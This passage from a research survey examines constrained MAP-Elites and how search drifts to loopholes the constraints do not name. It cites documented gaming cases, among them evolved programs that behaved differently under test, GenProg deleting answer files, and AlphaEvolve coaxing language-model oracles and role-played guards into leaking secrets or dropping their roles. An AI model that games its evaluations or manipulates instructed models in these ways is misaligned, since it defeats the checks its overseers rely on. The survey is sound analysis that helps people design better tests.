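| Uneven, 1,000 robots | 0 | 85% | 1,377 s | 62% |
| | 1 | 96% | 27 s | 8% |
| | 5 | 86% | 15,656 s | 84% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of α = 5 to how the solver chooses among equally small repairs. It picks one arbitrarily, which disturbs the regular pattern of shelves that keeps traffic moving. A network whose layouts need little repair avoids this.

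The results for the even warehouse fit the explanation that less repair made the layouts better, but those for the uneven warehouse do not. In the uneven warehouse, the layout for α = 5 needed far more repair than the one for α = 1, yet it was much less prone to congestion. The reward guides the search, but Zhang and colleagues then picked the network with the highest throughput, whatever its Δ. Each row also describes a single layout, so chance may explain part of the pattern. The reward looks promising, but these figures don't establish that less repair improved the layouts.

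In a third test, on factory floors, the search relied on the solver despite the reward. Robots visit three types of workstation in turn, and the rules require at least one of each. The best network drew no workstations, so the solver placed them all. Workstations had a weight of 5 and other tiles a weight of 1 to prevent this, but a workstation that survives the repair adds only 4/1,188 (about 0.003) more to f_opt than an unchanged floor tile does. A hundred such workstations would add 0.34 more than floor tiles would, while the throughput was 6.82.

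The large version of the factory still had no congestion in any of 20 runs, although the repair took more than four hours. The problems with relying on the repairer are thus mainly how long it takes and how unpredictable its results are. Zhang and colleagues found that some combinations of a network's layout and the solver's random seed led to congestion, and they suggest repeating the repair with another seed when this happens.

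Repair also makes an archive harder to interpret. The descriptors come from the repaired design, so repair may move a candidate to a different cell. If a cell stays empty, the user cannot tell whether the search never produced designs for that cell or the solver always turned them into something else. Repair can also make different candidates identical. In the *Zelda* study, two levels, each missing a different piece of the outer wall, were the same after repair.

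### Building with a constraint solver

WaveFunctionCollapse is an algorithm that places tiles under rules about which tiles may be neighbours. At first, every cell of the map could hold any tile. The algorithm picks the undecided cell with the least uncertainty, chooses one of its remaining tiles at random according to their weights, and removes from the surrounding cells every tile that no longer fits. It repeats this until the map is complete or some cell has no options left, which is called a contradiction.

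To decide which cell comes next, it calculates the entropy of each cell's options,

H = log(Σ wᵢ) − (Σ wᵢ log wᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of option i. Two options with equal weights give H = 0.69, while weights of 9 and 1 give 0.33, so the second cell would come first.

WaveFunctionCollapse works locally, so it cannot optimise a property of the whole map, such as path length. *A Markovian Framing of WaveFunctionCollapse for Procedurally Generating Aesthetically Complex Environments* therefore puts it inside an evolutionary search. Each solution lists a set of tile preferences for every placement. WaveFunctionCollapse rules out the tiles that would break the neighbour rules and places the most preferred of the rest, so the search only has to optimise the objective.

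The study compared this with two methods that evolve the tiles directly and must satisfy both demands at once. One subtracts the number of violations from the score, and the other is FI-2Pop. The task was to make a map whose longest shortest path, the distance between the two path tiles that are furthest apart, had an exact target length. The new method had two versions, one listing the preferences in order of placement and the other by position on the map. The table gives the share of runs that fully succeeded.

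| Target length | Solver, by order | Solver, by position | Penalty | FI-2Pop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 98% | 95% | 84% |
| 50 | 97% | 95% | 65% | 49% |
| 60 | 84% | 72% | 16% | 8% |
| 70 | 35% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The advantage grew when the map also had to be a flowery field without water or hills. With a target of 30, the two solver versions succeeded in 90 and 30 per cent of runs, and the other methods never succeeded.

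This is good evidence for giving neighbour rules to a solver, but it has limits. Every method used a small population of 48, which the study acknowledges may have put FI-2Pop at a disadvantage. The comparison counts generations rather than computing time, so it leaves out the extra work of running the solver for every map. None of the methods kept an archive, so the study doesn't test whether MAP-Elites would benefit. It does suggest quality-diversity search as a remedy for the failures at long path lengths.

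The solver may also fail to finish a map. If it reaches a contradiction, the attempt ends with a score of −1,000, and the search has to learn to avoid contradictions.

### A site planner built on MAP-Elites

*Generative Design through Quality-Diversity Data Synthesis and Language Models* (Gaier, Stoddart and colleagues, 2024) combines WaveFunctionCollapse with MAP-Elites in a system called TileGPT. The system plans sites for prefabricated apartment blocks on a grid of 25 by 15 tiles. The objective is the share of non-empty tiles, and the five descriptors include the number of apartments and the size of the largest park.

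A small change in the tile weights can alter an early choice and with it the whole plan, so offspring may not resemble their parents and the search becomes little better than random. To keep them similar, each solution also contains a random seed and a list of fixed tiles that the solver must place first. Mutation adds one to four tiles from the parent's finished plan to this list, or removes some from it. All the fixed tiles come from one valid plan, so at least one valid completion exists.

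MAP-Elites produced 50,000 plans in this way, and the team used them to train a small language model. A user describes a site in words, the model sketches it with broad categories such as building or park, and WaveFunctionCollapse fills in the exact tiles. This model followed the descriptions better in nearly every category than one trained on randomly generated plans, and WaveFunctionCollapse could complete more of its sketches.

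It was weaker at matching the requested number of apartments. The model draws the outline of a building, but the solver and its random seed determine where the walls go, and hence how many apartments there are. As with the factory floors, the solver's rules do not constrain a property that the user cares about.

### What the guarantee covers

Repair and construction methods guarantee only the rules they are given. In TileGPT, a plan is complete if neighbouring tiles fit together, and the rules for which tiles fit come from five example plans. A complete plan may therefore have too little daylight or no fire escape. It also cannot contain a sound combination of tiles that is missing from the examples. These rules can also affect later models. *FLOORA* (2026), which presents a language model for architectural design, uses TileGPT plans as the first stage of its training data and attributes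 their validity to TileGPT.

Even a carefully written rule can miss a case. In *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) generated kitchens for the cooking game *Overcooked* using mixed-integer repair and another variant of MAP-Elites. Their program checks that the human can reach the robot and all the equipment, from which they infer that the robot can reach the equipment too. They acknowledge in a footnote that this fails if the floor is a single narrow corridor, where the two cannot pass each other, but they found the rule sufficient in practice for large kitchens.

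Mutating tiles directly with ordinary MAP-Elites produced kitchens that were solvable after repair but included empty rooms, which no rule forbade. The repaired *Zelda* levels may also put the key right beside the door. The shortest path between the key and the door averaged 8.6 tiles, compared with 12.5 in the human-made levels.

In *Evolutionary Level Repair*, Bhaumik, Yannakakis and colleagues (2025) used MAP-Elites itself to repair 20 broken levels of *Lode Runner*, a game in which the player must collect all the gold. The easiest way to make all the gold reachable is to delete the unreachable pieces, so they did not let mutation add or remove gold. The search repaired every level, changing an average of four to eight tiles depending on how broken the level was.

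The descriptors were the numbers of ladders and ropes added. When a repair needed no more of either, the search sometimes added useless ones to fill another cell. Bhaumik and colleagues propose counting only the ladders and ropes that the player uses. Their playability test also ignores enemies and checks each piece of gold separately, so a level with gold in two inescapable pits could pass even though the player can collect from only one of them.

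## Why search may move to loopholes the constraints do not name

Bhaumik and colleagues propose counting only the ladders and ropes that a player uses, which would close one loophole in their level repairs. But the search would still try to fill the cells for levels with extra ladders, so it might place a pointless ladder where the player has to climb it. Similarly, if a designer adds a constraint that bans the best-scoring exploit but leaves the objective unchanged, the best solution still permitted may be a similar exploit.

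### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, named this problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. If a search ranks X highest and a designer adds a penalty meant to exclude X, the next-best option may be the one most similar to X that escapes the penalty, because whatever made X score well also makes similar options score well. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI system with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it switches to cocaine. After further bans, it considers inventing a new drug or paying people to administer heroin.

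Yudkowsky expects this to happen under three conditions:

- The search can find similar options that do well for the same reason as the blocked one.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all of these options.
- The designer has no exact definition of a good outcome.

Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because anyone can check all nine squares and see that none is nearly equivalent to the centre. Chess is too complex to check this way, but it fails the third condition because its rules define exactly which final positions are wins.

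MAP-Elites generally meets the first condition, since mutation makes near copies of parents and the objective scores them regardless of why they do well. The algorithm doesn't need to represent the loophole. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains, retaining high-scoring outputs can be enough to make a rare scoring error common. The other two conditions depend on the problem. For example, it is easy to check that a warehouse layout has a fixed number of shelves, but nobody can list every way a bullet hell level might be dull.

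In Yudkowsky's story, new exploits appear as the system becomes more capable and considers more options. The search space in MAP-Elites is usually fixed, but a longer run reaches more of it. A ban that seems to work after 10,000 evaluations may therefore fail after a million.

### Two exploits in three cells

Suppose the intended solutions to a problem score 5, exploit A scores 9 and exploit B scores 7. An archive has three cells. Cell 1 can hold an intended solution or A, cell 2 can hold any of the three, and cell 3 can hold only B. If the search finds everything that can reach each cell, the archive develops as follows:

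| Rule | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | A, 9 | A, 9 | B, 7 | 25 |
| Penalty of 3 on A | A, 6 | B, 7 | B, 7 | 20 |
| Ban on A | Intended, 5 | B, 7 | B, 7 | 19 |
| Ban on A and B | Intended, 5 | Intended, 5 | Empty | 10 |

Within one archive, banning A removes an exploit from cell 1 but redirects the search to another exploit, B, in cell 2. The outcome in each cell depends on the best permitted solution that can reach it. A search for a single best solution would return A before the ban and B after it, so its only output would still be an exploit.

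Cell 3 held B from the start, so B's presence there after the ban is not redirection. To measure redirection, a designer has to compare the same cells before and after adding the constraint. Here the number of cells with B rises from one to two, while the number with any exploit falls from three to two.

A weak penalty can redirect the search without removing any exploits. A penalty above 2 lets B displace A in cell 2, but the intended solution wins cell 1 only if the penalty exceeds 4. With a penalty of 3, the archive still contains only exploits.

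If the designer bans A and also changes the objective so that intended solutions score 8 instead of 5, those solutions win cell 2 as well. B stays in cell 3 because no intended solution can reach that cell. Removing B requires either banning it or choosing different descriptors.

The ban also changes which solutions reproduce. With uniform selection, B supplies a third of the parents before the ban and two thirds after it. The search may then produce more variants of B, some of which could reach cells that B did not occupy before.

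Methods that keep infeasible solutions may strengthen this effect. In FI-MAP-Elites, a banned exploit can survive in the infeasible archive, which supplies half of the parents. If the feasibility score measures how close a solution comes to passing, it favours versions of A that barely break the ban, and their offspring may barely satisfy it. These methods are used partly because they can find good solutions near the feasible boundary, but this ability could also help the search find the nearest unblocked exploit. Sfikas and colleagues did not test this, because their experiments include no ban on a known exploit.

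### Optimising an incomplete list

The three-cell example assumes a high-scoring exploit is available. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective always leads to a bad outcome.

In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. An optimiser receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of these attributes, where J is less than L. The model makes three main assumptions:

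- Attributes compete for resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ.
- Optimisation is complete, meaning that the proxy eventually approaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if it has none.

The first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy rewards. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final.

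This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem adds the condition that, for any level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that much utility is closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any utility level u, however low, complete optimisation repeatedly brings utility down to u or below if the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. If the proxy converges to its highest value, utility eventually stays at or below u.

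Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best possible state has all four at 5, for a utility of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement quality raises each to about 7.1 and lowers the other two to zero, for a utility of about 14.1. If utility started above that level, the optimisation reduces it.

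Constraining an attribute that the objective omits raises that attribute's minimum but does not protect other omitted attributes. For example, if diversity were required to be at least 3, complete optimisation would push it down to exactly 3, and community well-being would still fall to zero.

### Whether an archive search meets the assumptions

A MAP-Elites run with a limited budget does not meet the assumption of complete optimisation. Its archive can have full coverage long before the search has optimised the cells. Bossek and Sudholt (2023) studied a simple version of the algorithm in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, using strings of n zeros and ones and one cell for each possible number of ones. For any objective, the expected time to fill all cells grows no faster than n² log n, but finding the best string in every cell can take exponential time. With n = 100, the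 middle cell has about 10²⁹ possible strings. If only one of them scores well and the other scores do not indicate where it is, the search is unlikely to find it.

The assumption about resources may also fail. In a bullet hell level, making bullets more threatening tends to reduce survival, so these two properties compete. But if the bullets' colours do not affect survival, selecting for survival does not push them to get worse or better. Talakat's survival score also stops at 1, so removing more bullets from a level that has reached 1 does not raise its score, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy always rises when its attributes increase.

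In effect, each cell has its own minimum values for the properties that the descriptors measure. For example, a level in a high-entropy cell must make the artificial player change its movements often, even though the objective doesn't reward this. Properties that the descriptors don't measure can still fall.

The theorems therefore do not guarantee that a practical archive will fill with exploits, nor do they show that a limited budget is safe. Some exploits are much easier to find than good solutions. For example, a level with no bullets may appear in the first random batch, while a demanding but survivable one may take thousands of generations. If the search stops before it finds something better, the exploit can remain in the archive.

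A limited amount of optimisation can help. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, for a family of methods controlled by a single setting, that as optimisation of a proxy gets stronger, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the turning point is called the "hacking threshold". An archive has no such single setting, and its cells improve at different rates. One cell might pass its threshold while another still holds a poor random solution, so no single stopping time would suit both.

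### Extensions and replies

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion without assuming a state that can become arbitrarily bad. In their model, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which an evaluation covers. The agent's weight on quality i is

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it,
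(1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Here wᵢ is the quality's true value, rᵢ is its reward in the evaluation, and λ is how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into qualities the evaluation does not cover.

For example, suppose two equally valuable qualities each grow with the square root of the effort spent on them. The evaluation covers one and rewards it at its true value, and λ is 0.5. The weights are then 1 and 0.5, so the agent spends 80 per cent of its effort on the covered quality instead of the ideal 50 per cent. The distortion is unavoidable but small, leaving total quality about 5 per cent below its maximum. MAP-Elites selects only by its written rules, which corresponds to λ = 1, just outside the range of the model. In that limit, the uncovered quality would get no effort.

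As Wang and Huang acknowledge, the result does not apply when the evaluation covers every quality. This is possible in formal verification, but they consider it unrealistic for general AI systems. They also argue that a single overall score can control only one direction of quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* is rightly more cautious, noting that a single score can rank solutions perfectly for a particular task. Even in Wang and Huang's model, a score equal to the total true value would lead to the ideal division of effort.

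Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest two remedies. The first is to hold all omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but this is difficult if nobody can list those attributes. The second is to keep revising the proxy so that it includes the attributes for which a unit of resources currently adds the most utility. This guarantees improvement if the revisions are frequent enough and the optimiser does not waste resources.

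Commenting on this result in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, a contributor named Flo found it interesting that the frequency of revisions matters even when changes to the world are reversible. Exploits are easier to correct in an archive search because it produces designs, not changes to the world. A designer who notices an exploit after a run can discard the archive, revise the constraints and start again, though this takes more computing time. This safeguard is lost if a program uses the elites without anyone inspecting them first.

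Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, gives a more basic reply in the comments on Yudkowsky's entry. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build advanced systems that maximise an explicit goal and exclude bad solutions with improvised penalties, because the approach looks "totally doomed". On this view, the argument is a reason to choose another kind of system. But constrained MAP-Elites also combines an explicit objective with a list of exclusions, so its users still face the problem.

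### Banning an exploit or stating the requirement

The argument that search will move to another loophole is strongest when a constraint describes a particular exploit. For example, a search may produce maps with a wall between the player and the exit. If the constraint bans walls that span the map from top to bottom, the search can still enclose the exit in a small ring of walls. A constraint that requires a path from the player to the exit excludes both arrangements and every other way of cutting the player off, provided that the test for a path is correct.

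The ten-bullet rule lies between these extremes. It excludes all sparse levels, but it is meant to ensure that the player has to dodge. A more direct constraint would require that the motionless player from the replay test for Talakat levels dies.

| Bullet hell level | At least ten bullets in most frames | A motionless player dies |
|---|---|---|
| Empty screen | Fails | Fails |
| Ten bullets creep along the top edge | Passes | Fails |
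| Nine well-aimed bullets | Fails | Passes |
| Many bullets, but one step to the left is always safe | Passes | Passes |

The second rule excludes more exploits and admits a good level that the first one excludes. It still fails to exclude the last level, which requires moving once but not dodging throughout. A constraint that states a requirement rules out every solution that violates it, but a designer usually has several requirements in mind.

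Smith, Butler and Popović (2013), in *Quantifying over Play*, show how much the form of a requirement can matter. They generated puzzles for *Refraction*, a game in which players split and combine laser beams to make fractions. Their earlier tool guaranteed that each puzzle p had a suitable solution s:

there exist p and s such that Form(p) and Solves(s, p).

Requiring a puzzle to be well formed, written Form(p), was not enough, because players could often find another solution that avoided the mathematics. One hand-made puzzle was supposed to teach that 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/12. The designer added two beams of 1/6 to catch players who wrongly add the denominators as well. But 1/6 equals 2/12, so a player could solve the puzzle with one of these beams, without adding any fractions.

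Banning beams of 1/6 would remove only this shortcut. Smith and colleagues instead add a condition on every possible solution t:

for all t, if Solves(t, p), then Concept(t, p).

Concept(t, p) means that the solution uses the intended idea, here addition. The condition excludes shortcuts that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they avoid addition. It is also harder to check, because the program must consider all ways of playing the puzzle and not just find one that works. Smith and colleagues could do this for *Refraction*, whereas *Intentional Computational Level Design* considers a similar check impractical for *Super Mario Bros.*

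Even when a requirement is complete, search can also exploit a test that checks only part of it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes experiments with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses AI to evolve programs for mathematical problems. Some tests replaced a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, with checks at separate points, and the system exploited the gaps between those points. For example, cos(2πx) equals 1 at every whole number but −1 halfway between them, so a test only at whole numbers would accept it as positive.

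Yudkowsky recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. TileGPT does this on a small scale by taking its tile rules from example plans. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes treating bans as examples of a wider rule. A cleaning robot given separate bans on breaking white, blue and red vases should infer that it must not break any vase. But several rules may fit the same examples, and the simplest one is not always the intended one.

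### Whether a designer can run out of exploits

If there are finitely many kinds of exploit and each ban removes one kind without creating another, repeated bans eventually remove them all. In the three-cell archive, two bans are enough. But a fix that changes the rules of the problem can create new kinds of exploit. A comment on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes Douglas Lenat's account of a naval wargame in which new rules opened more loopholes than they closed.

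In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested repeated bans in simulations of 32 real regulations, after removing amendments that regulators had made to close loopholes. They trained a language model to propose high-scoring plans. Each time a plan successfully used a loophole, they added a written ban on it, and plans that violated a ban earned nothing. The model's plans exploited 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. Increasing the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 times delayed the first discovery but barely changed the number of loopholes the model found.

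Liu and colleagues extended five of these simulations from 10 to 100 rounds. The best scores mostly came early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Later plans often reused an earlier plan's mechanism and adapted it to the wording of the ban, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts. These plans tended to score lower, so the bans reduced what the model could gain.

Many of these loopholes were available from the start, like exploit B in cell 3, so not all of the discoveries were due to redirection. Sampling plans in a single pass, without any bans, found 54 per cent of the historical loopholes, and an evolutionary search found 53 per cent. In a separate test, many of the evolutionary search's apparently independent strategies soon failed as shared bans accumulated, while the trained model's strategies lasted longer. An AI model acted as the simulator and judged the matches, so the results illustrate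 the mechanism better than they predict its strength elsewhere.

In simulations with deliberately planted loopholes, discoveries levelled off much sooner, although the trained model had found only about half of the loopholes on the list. A search may therefore stop finding exploits before it has found them all.

Repeated patching can work very well when many tasks share one test. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, used AI models to attack and repair the automatic tests that score other AI systems. The success rate of previously reported exploits fell from 62 per cent to zero on KernelBench, where all tasks in the study share the same test, but from 50 to 39 per cent on the more varied Terminal Bench. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a reduction from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent after combining several protections, with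 almost no change in how often AI agents completed their tasks. No single protection achieved half of that reduction.

An archive can make this work faster because it shows many surviving exploits at once. A search for a single best solution finds A in one run and B only after the designer has banned A. The three-cell archive shows both in the first run, so the designer can look for one requirement that excludes both. This advantage depends on the descriptors, because without cell 3 the archive would keep A in cell 2 and would not show B until the designer banned A and ran the search again.

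## Recorded cases of constraints evaded, tightened or met in unintended ways

An archive can show several exploits at once, but most of what is known about the effects of banning one is anecdotal. Many of the anecdotes are in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, including the thick lens and Krcah's jumping creatures. Most of the searches described there had no archive, and designers often fixed the score or the simulator instead of adding a constraint.

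### A filter against faster replication

To study how populations evolve to withstand harmful mutations, the digital evolution researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop mutations from increasing his organisms' replication rate, which took him three attempts. The organisms were small programs that copied themselves, and those that performed certain tasks could run, and therefore replicate, faster.

After each mutation, Ofria's system tested how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate environment, and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Mutants that did not replicate during the test could not be faster than their parents, so they passed.

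Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms randomly performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs such a task half the time has a 50 per cent chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passes, it can replicate faster in the normal environment.

Repeating the test would have only partly solved the problem. An organism that performs the task half of the time would pass all ten of ten tests about once in 1,000 attempts, but one that skips it only 5 per cent of the time would pass all ten about 60 per cent of the time and still gain a little speed.

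The fix that worked was to track replication rates along each line of descent and eliminate, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism then gained nothing by behaving differently in a separate test.

All three attempts had the same requirement and differed only in how it was measured. A constraint can therefore match exactly what the designer wants and still fail because of its test. MAP-Elites has a similar weakness when the test involves chance, because it normally tests each solution only once, and a solution that passes by luck can keep its cell for the rest of the run.

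### Fixes that held and one that did not

Several other stories in the collection include both the repair and its result.

| Task | What evolved | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures should move quickly over land | Tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over | Let the energy of the starting position dissipate before scoring begins | The change prevented the exploit |
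| Simulated creatures should swim or jump | Creatures that gained energy from errors in the physics simulation | Correct the errors | Many realistic ways of moving evolved |
| Robots in a video game should walk around walls | A wiggle that carried them up the walls | Correct a bug in the game engine | The robots walked around the walls |
| Neural networks should learn which objects are poisonous | Networks that simply alternated between eating and not eating, because food and poison always alternated | Present the objects in random order | The change solved the problem |
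| Find a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | All the atoms at the same point in space | Prevent atoms from overlapping completely | The search found another physically impossible arrangement |

The four successful repairs removed whatever made the exploit score well. For instance, Karl Sims, who evolved the creatures in the first two rows, made falling over earn nothing rather than banning tall bodies. Krcah's new measure of jumping, by contrast, still let a tall body score well by falling over.

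The carbon case most closely resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem. The physicists' energy model had more than one error, and their patch corrected only the one the search had exposed. They ended the collaboration after the second impossible result, so nobody knows how many more patches the model would have needed.

Correcting a bug is generally easier than defining a good game level, so the repairs in the table may have worked better than constraints on a vaguer requirement would.

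### Walking without touching the ground with a foot

MAP-Elites produced one of the best-known surprises in the collection. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully et al., 2014) used the algorithm to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. A simulated search first filled an archive with different ways of walking. If the real robot later broke a leg, it could try gaits from the archive until it found one that worked.

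A MAP-Elites search for fast gaits for a six-legged robot used six descriptors, the shares of time that each foot spent on the ground. The team expected the cell where all six shares were zero to stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, with its feet in the air. The simulation ignored contact during the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position did not affect the descriptors.

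Only gaits without foot contact could compete for that cell, although foot contact was allowed elsewhere in the archive. Whether the elbow gait is an exploit depends on what the cell was meant to contain. Lehman and colleagues list the gait among unexpected but valid solutions. They also describe the cell as one for walking without using any legs, and by that description the gait exploits a loophole, because elbows are parts of legs.

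The gait is better described as a useful discovery for the archive's purpose. The designers wanted a wide choice of gaits for a damaged robot, and one that needs no feet could help if the feet are broken. It also did no harm to the rest of the archive, since it filled a cell that the team had expected to be empty. However, the robot was simulated, so before relying on the gait, an engineer would have to check that the real robot can turn over and that its elbows can bear the load.

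If the simulator had counted contact by any part of a leg, the elbow gait would have belonged in another cell. Cully and colleagues also tried the energy spent on moving each leg as a descriptor. The elbow gait uses plenty of this energy, so it would not have belonged in a cell for gaits that use none.

Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find many ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could neither open nor close, which should have left the arm able only to push the box. The search instead found a way to strike the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers apart and became wedged between them. The arm could then carry the box to many positions.

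The gripper rule blocked the usual way of grasping but left others possible. The trick would be valuable in a factory with a broken gripper, but it invalidates a test of what an arm can do without grasping. A better constraint for that test would require the box to stay on the table. Lehman and colleagues do not report trying to prevent the trick, so the case does not show what would have happened under a corrected constraint.

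### Tests as constraints on evolved programs

In evolutionary program search, each solution is a computer program, and correctness tests act as the constraints. GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores a program by the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues describe three of its exploits:

- Testers checked whether the output of a sorting program was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which the test did not count as out of order.
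- In another project, a test compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that program and to others.
- A limit on processor time was meant to stop programs from running endlessly. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time.

Lehman and colleagues say that changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to properly repaired programs, but they do not say how many changes this took. In the sorting case, the form of the change matters. If the testers banned only empty lists, a program could return a single zero. If they also required the right length, it could return a list of zeros. Requiring the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, in sorted order, would rule out all three outputs. A program could still store the answers to the tested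 lists, so the testers would also need lists that the search has not seen.

AlphaEvolve uses a language model to change programs. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's developers mention that its program store was inspired by MAP-Elites and by methods that evolve several populations on separate "islands", but they give no further details. OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, gives each island its own MAP-Elites grid, with descriptors such as program complexity. The loopholes AlphaEvolve found are therefore evidence about a related kind of search, but they do not show what happened in particular grid cells.

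Newer systems differ in what they do with failed programs. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a grid that holds only successfully evaluated programs and a separate record of every attempt, including failures. *CUCo* (2026), which describes a search for faster code on graphics processors, makes more use of failures. Its language model receives earlier failures as well as successes when it edits a program. Infeasible solutions thus help guide the search, as they do in FI-MAP-Elites, but partly by showing the model which changes to avoid.

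### Rounding errors and exact checks in mathematics

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. They observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. They had to deal with tests that checked a function only at separate points, as well as rounding errors, degenerate shapes and unreliable language models.

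Computers usually store real numbers only approximately, so a test of whether two lengths are equal has to tolerate a small error. A search may then find objects that pass only because of that error. One problem asked for seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1, each touching all the others. Two such cylinders touch if the distance between their axes is exactly 2, so AlphaEvolve minimised

Σ (2 − dᵢⱼ)²,

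where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the axes of cylinders i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs.

Numerical inaccuracies in this calculation could give nearly parallel cylinders a falsely low sum, so Georgiev and colleagues required all the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. AlphaEvolve then reduced the sum to about 10⁻²³ for seven cylinders, but could not get it below 0.003 for eight. A sum of 10⁻²³ does not prove that the cylinders touch exactly, but it is close enough to zero for mathematicians to start constructing a proof. Other researchers had already proved that seven such cylinders exist.

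In another problem, the team adjusted the score instead. AlphaEvolve searched for a convex polygon in which every vertex is equally far from four others. Moving some points very close together, or very far apart, can make unequal distances look nearly equal. The team therefore fixed the polygon's overall size and divided each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side, so that halving that side quadruples the error, other things being equal. This prevented the simplest exploits, and AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is equally far from three others, but none with four.

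Rejection can also exclude suspicious cases. When the team searched for sets of points that contain no convex polygon with a given number of corners, they gave a score of minus infinity to any set with two points too close together or three points almost in a line. Such a cutoff may also reject a valid solution that contains a very thin triangle.

Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors, but it can narrow the search. To count how often a set of lines passes through a set of points, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. A program can then decide with certainty whether a point lies on a line. Some arrangements cannot be drawn within these limits, so the search could never find them.

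A cautious estimate can sometimes replace an exact calculation. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, the task is to find the largest object that fits through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so the team instead moved a cloud of points in very small steps and counted only the volume that provably stayed inside the corridor. They estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best sofa at 1.84 and can guarantee at least 1.81, which exceeds their estimate of 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

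None of these safeguards helps if the tests leave out cases that matter. For a tiling problem, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works on square grids of any size, but scored its methods only on perfect-square sizes, such as 16 and 25. It found the best tiling for every perfect square, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent. They suggest testing all sizes next.

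*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also describes mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, states that the mathematician is responsible for designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

### When a language model enforces the rule

Georgiev and colleagues also let evolved programs query language models. In one game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could, at a penalty, ask simple questions of an oracle, a cheap language model that had been given the function and told never to reveal it completely. AlphaEvolve found phrasings that sometimes made the oracle include the function in its answer. The best programs were then separated by how quickly they could get it to do so.

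The team responded by accepting only "yes" or "no" from the oracle and treating any other answer as "yes". The function could no longer leak this way, and the team reports no other leak. The cheap model often gave wrong answers, so the programs were less reliable than the team had hoped, but they still beat programs that could not use language models.

In a logic puzzle, cheap language models played guards who had to lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules. AlphaEvolve soon found a perfect strategy, but it earned $83 on average instead of the full $110 because the models misunderstood its complicated questions. AlphaEvolve then tried simpler wording and found questions that made the models abandon their roles, which earned the full $110. Only the instructions given to the models enforced the guards' rules. The team did not report a fix.

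### Graphics code that passed a flawed test

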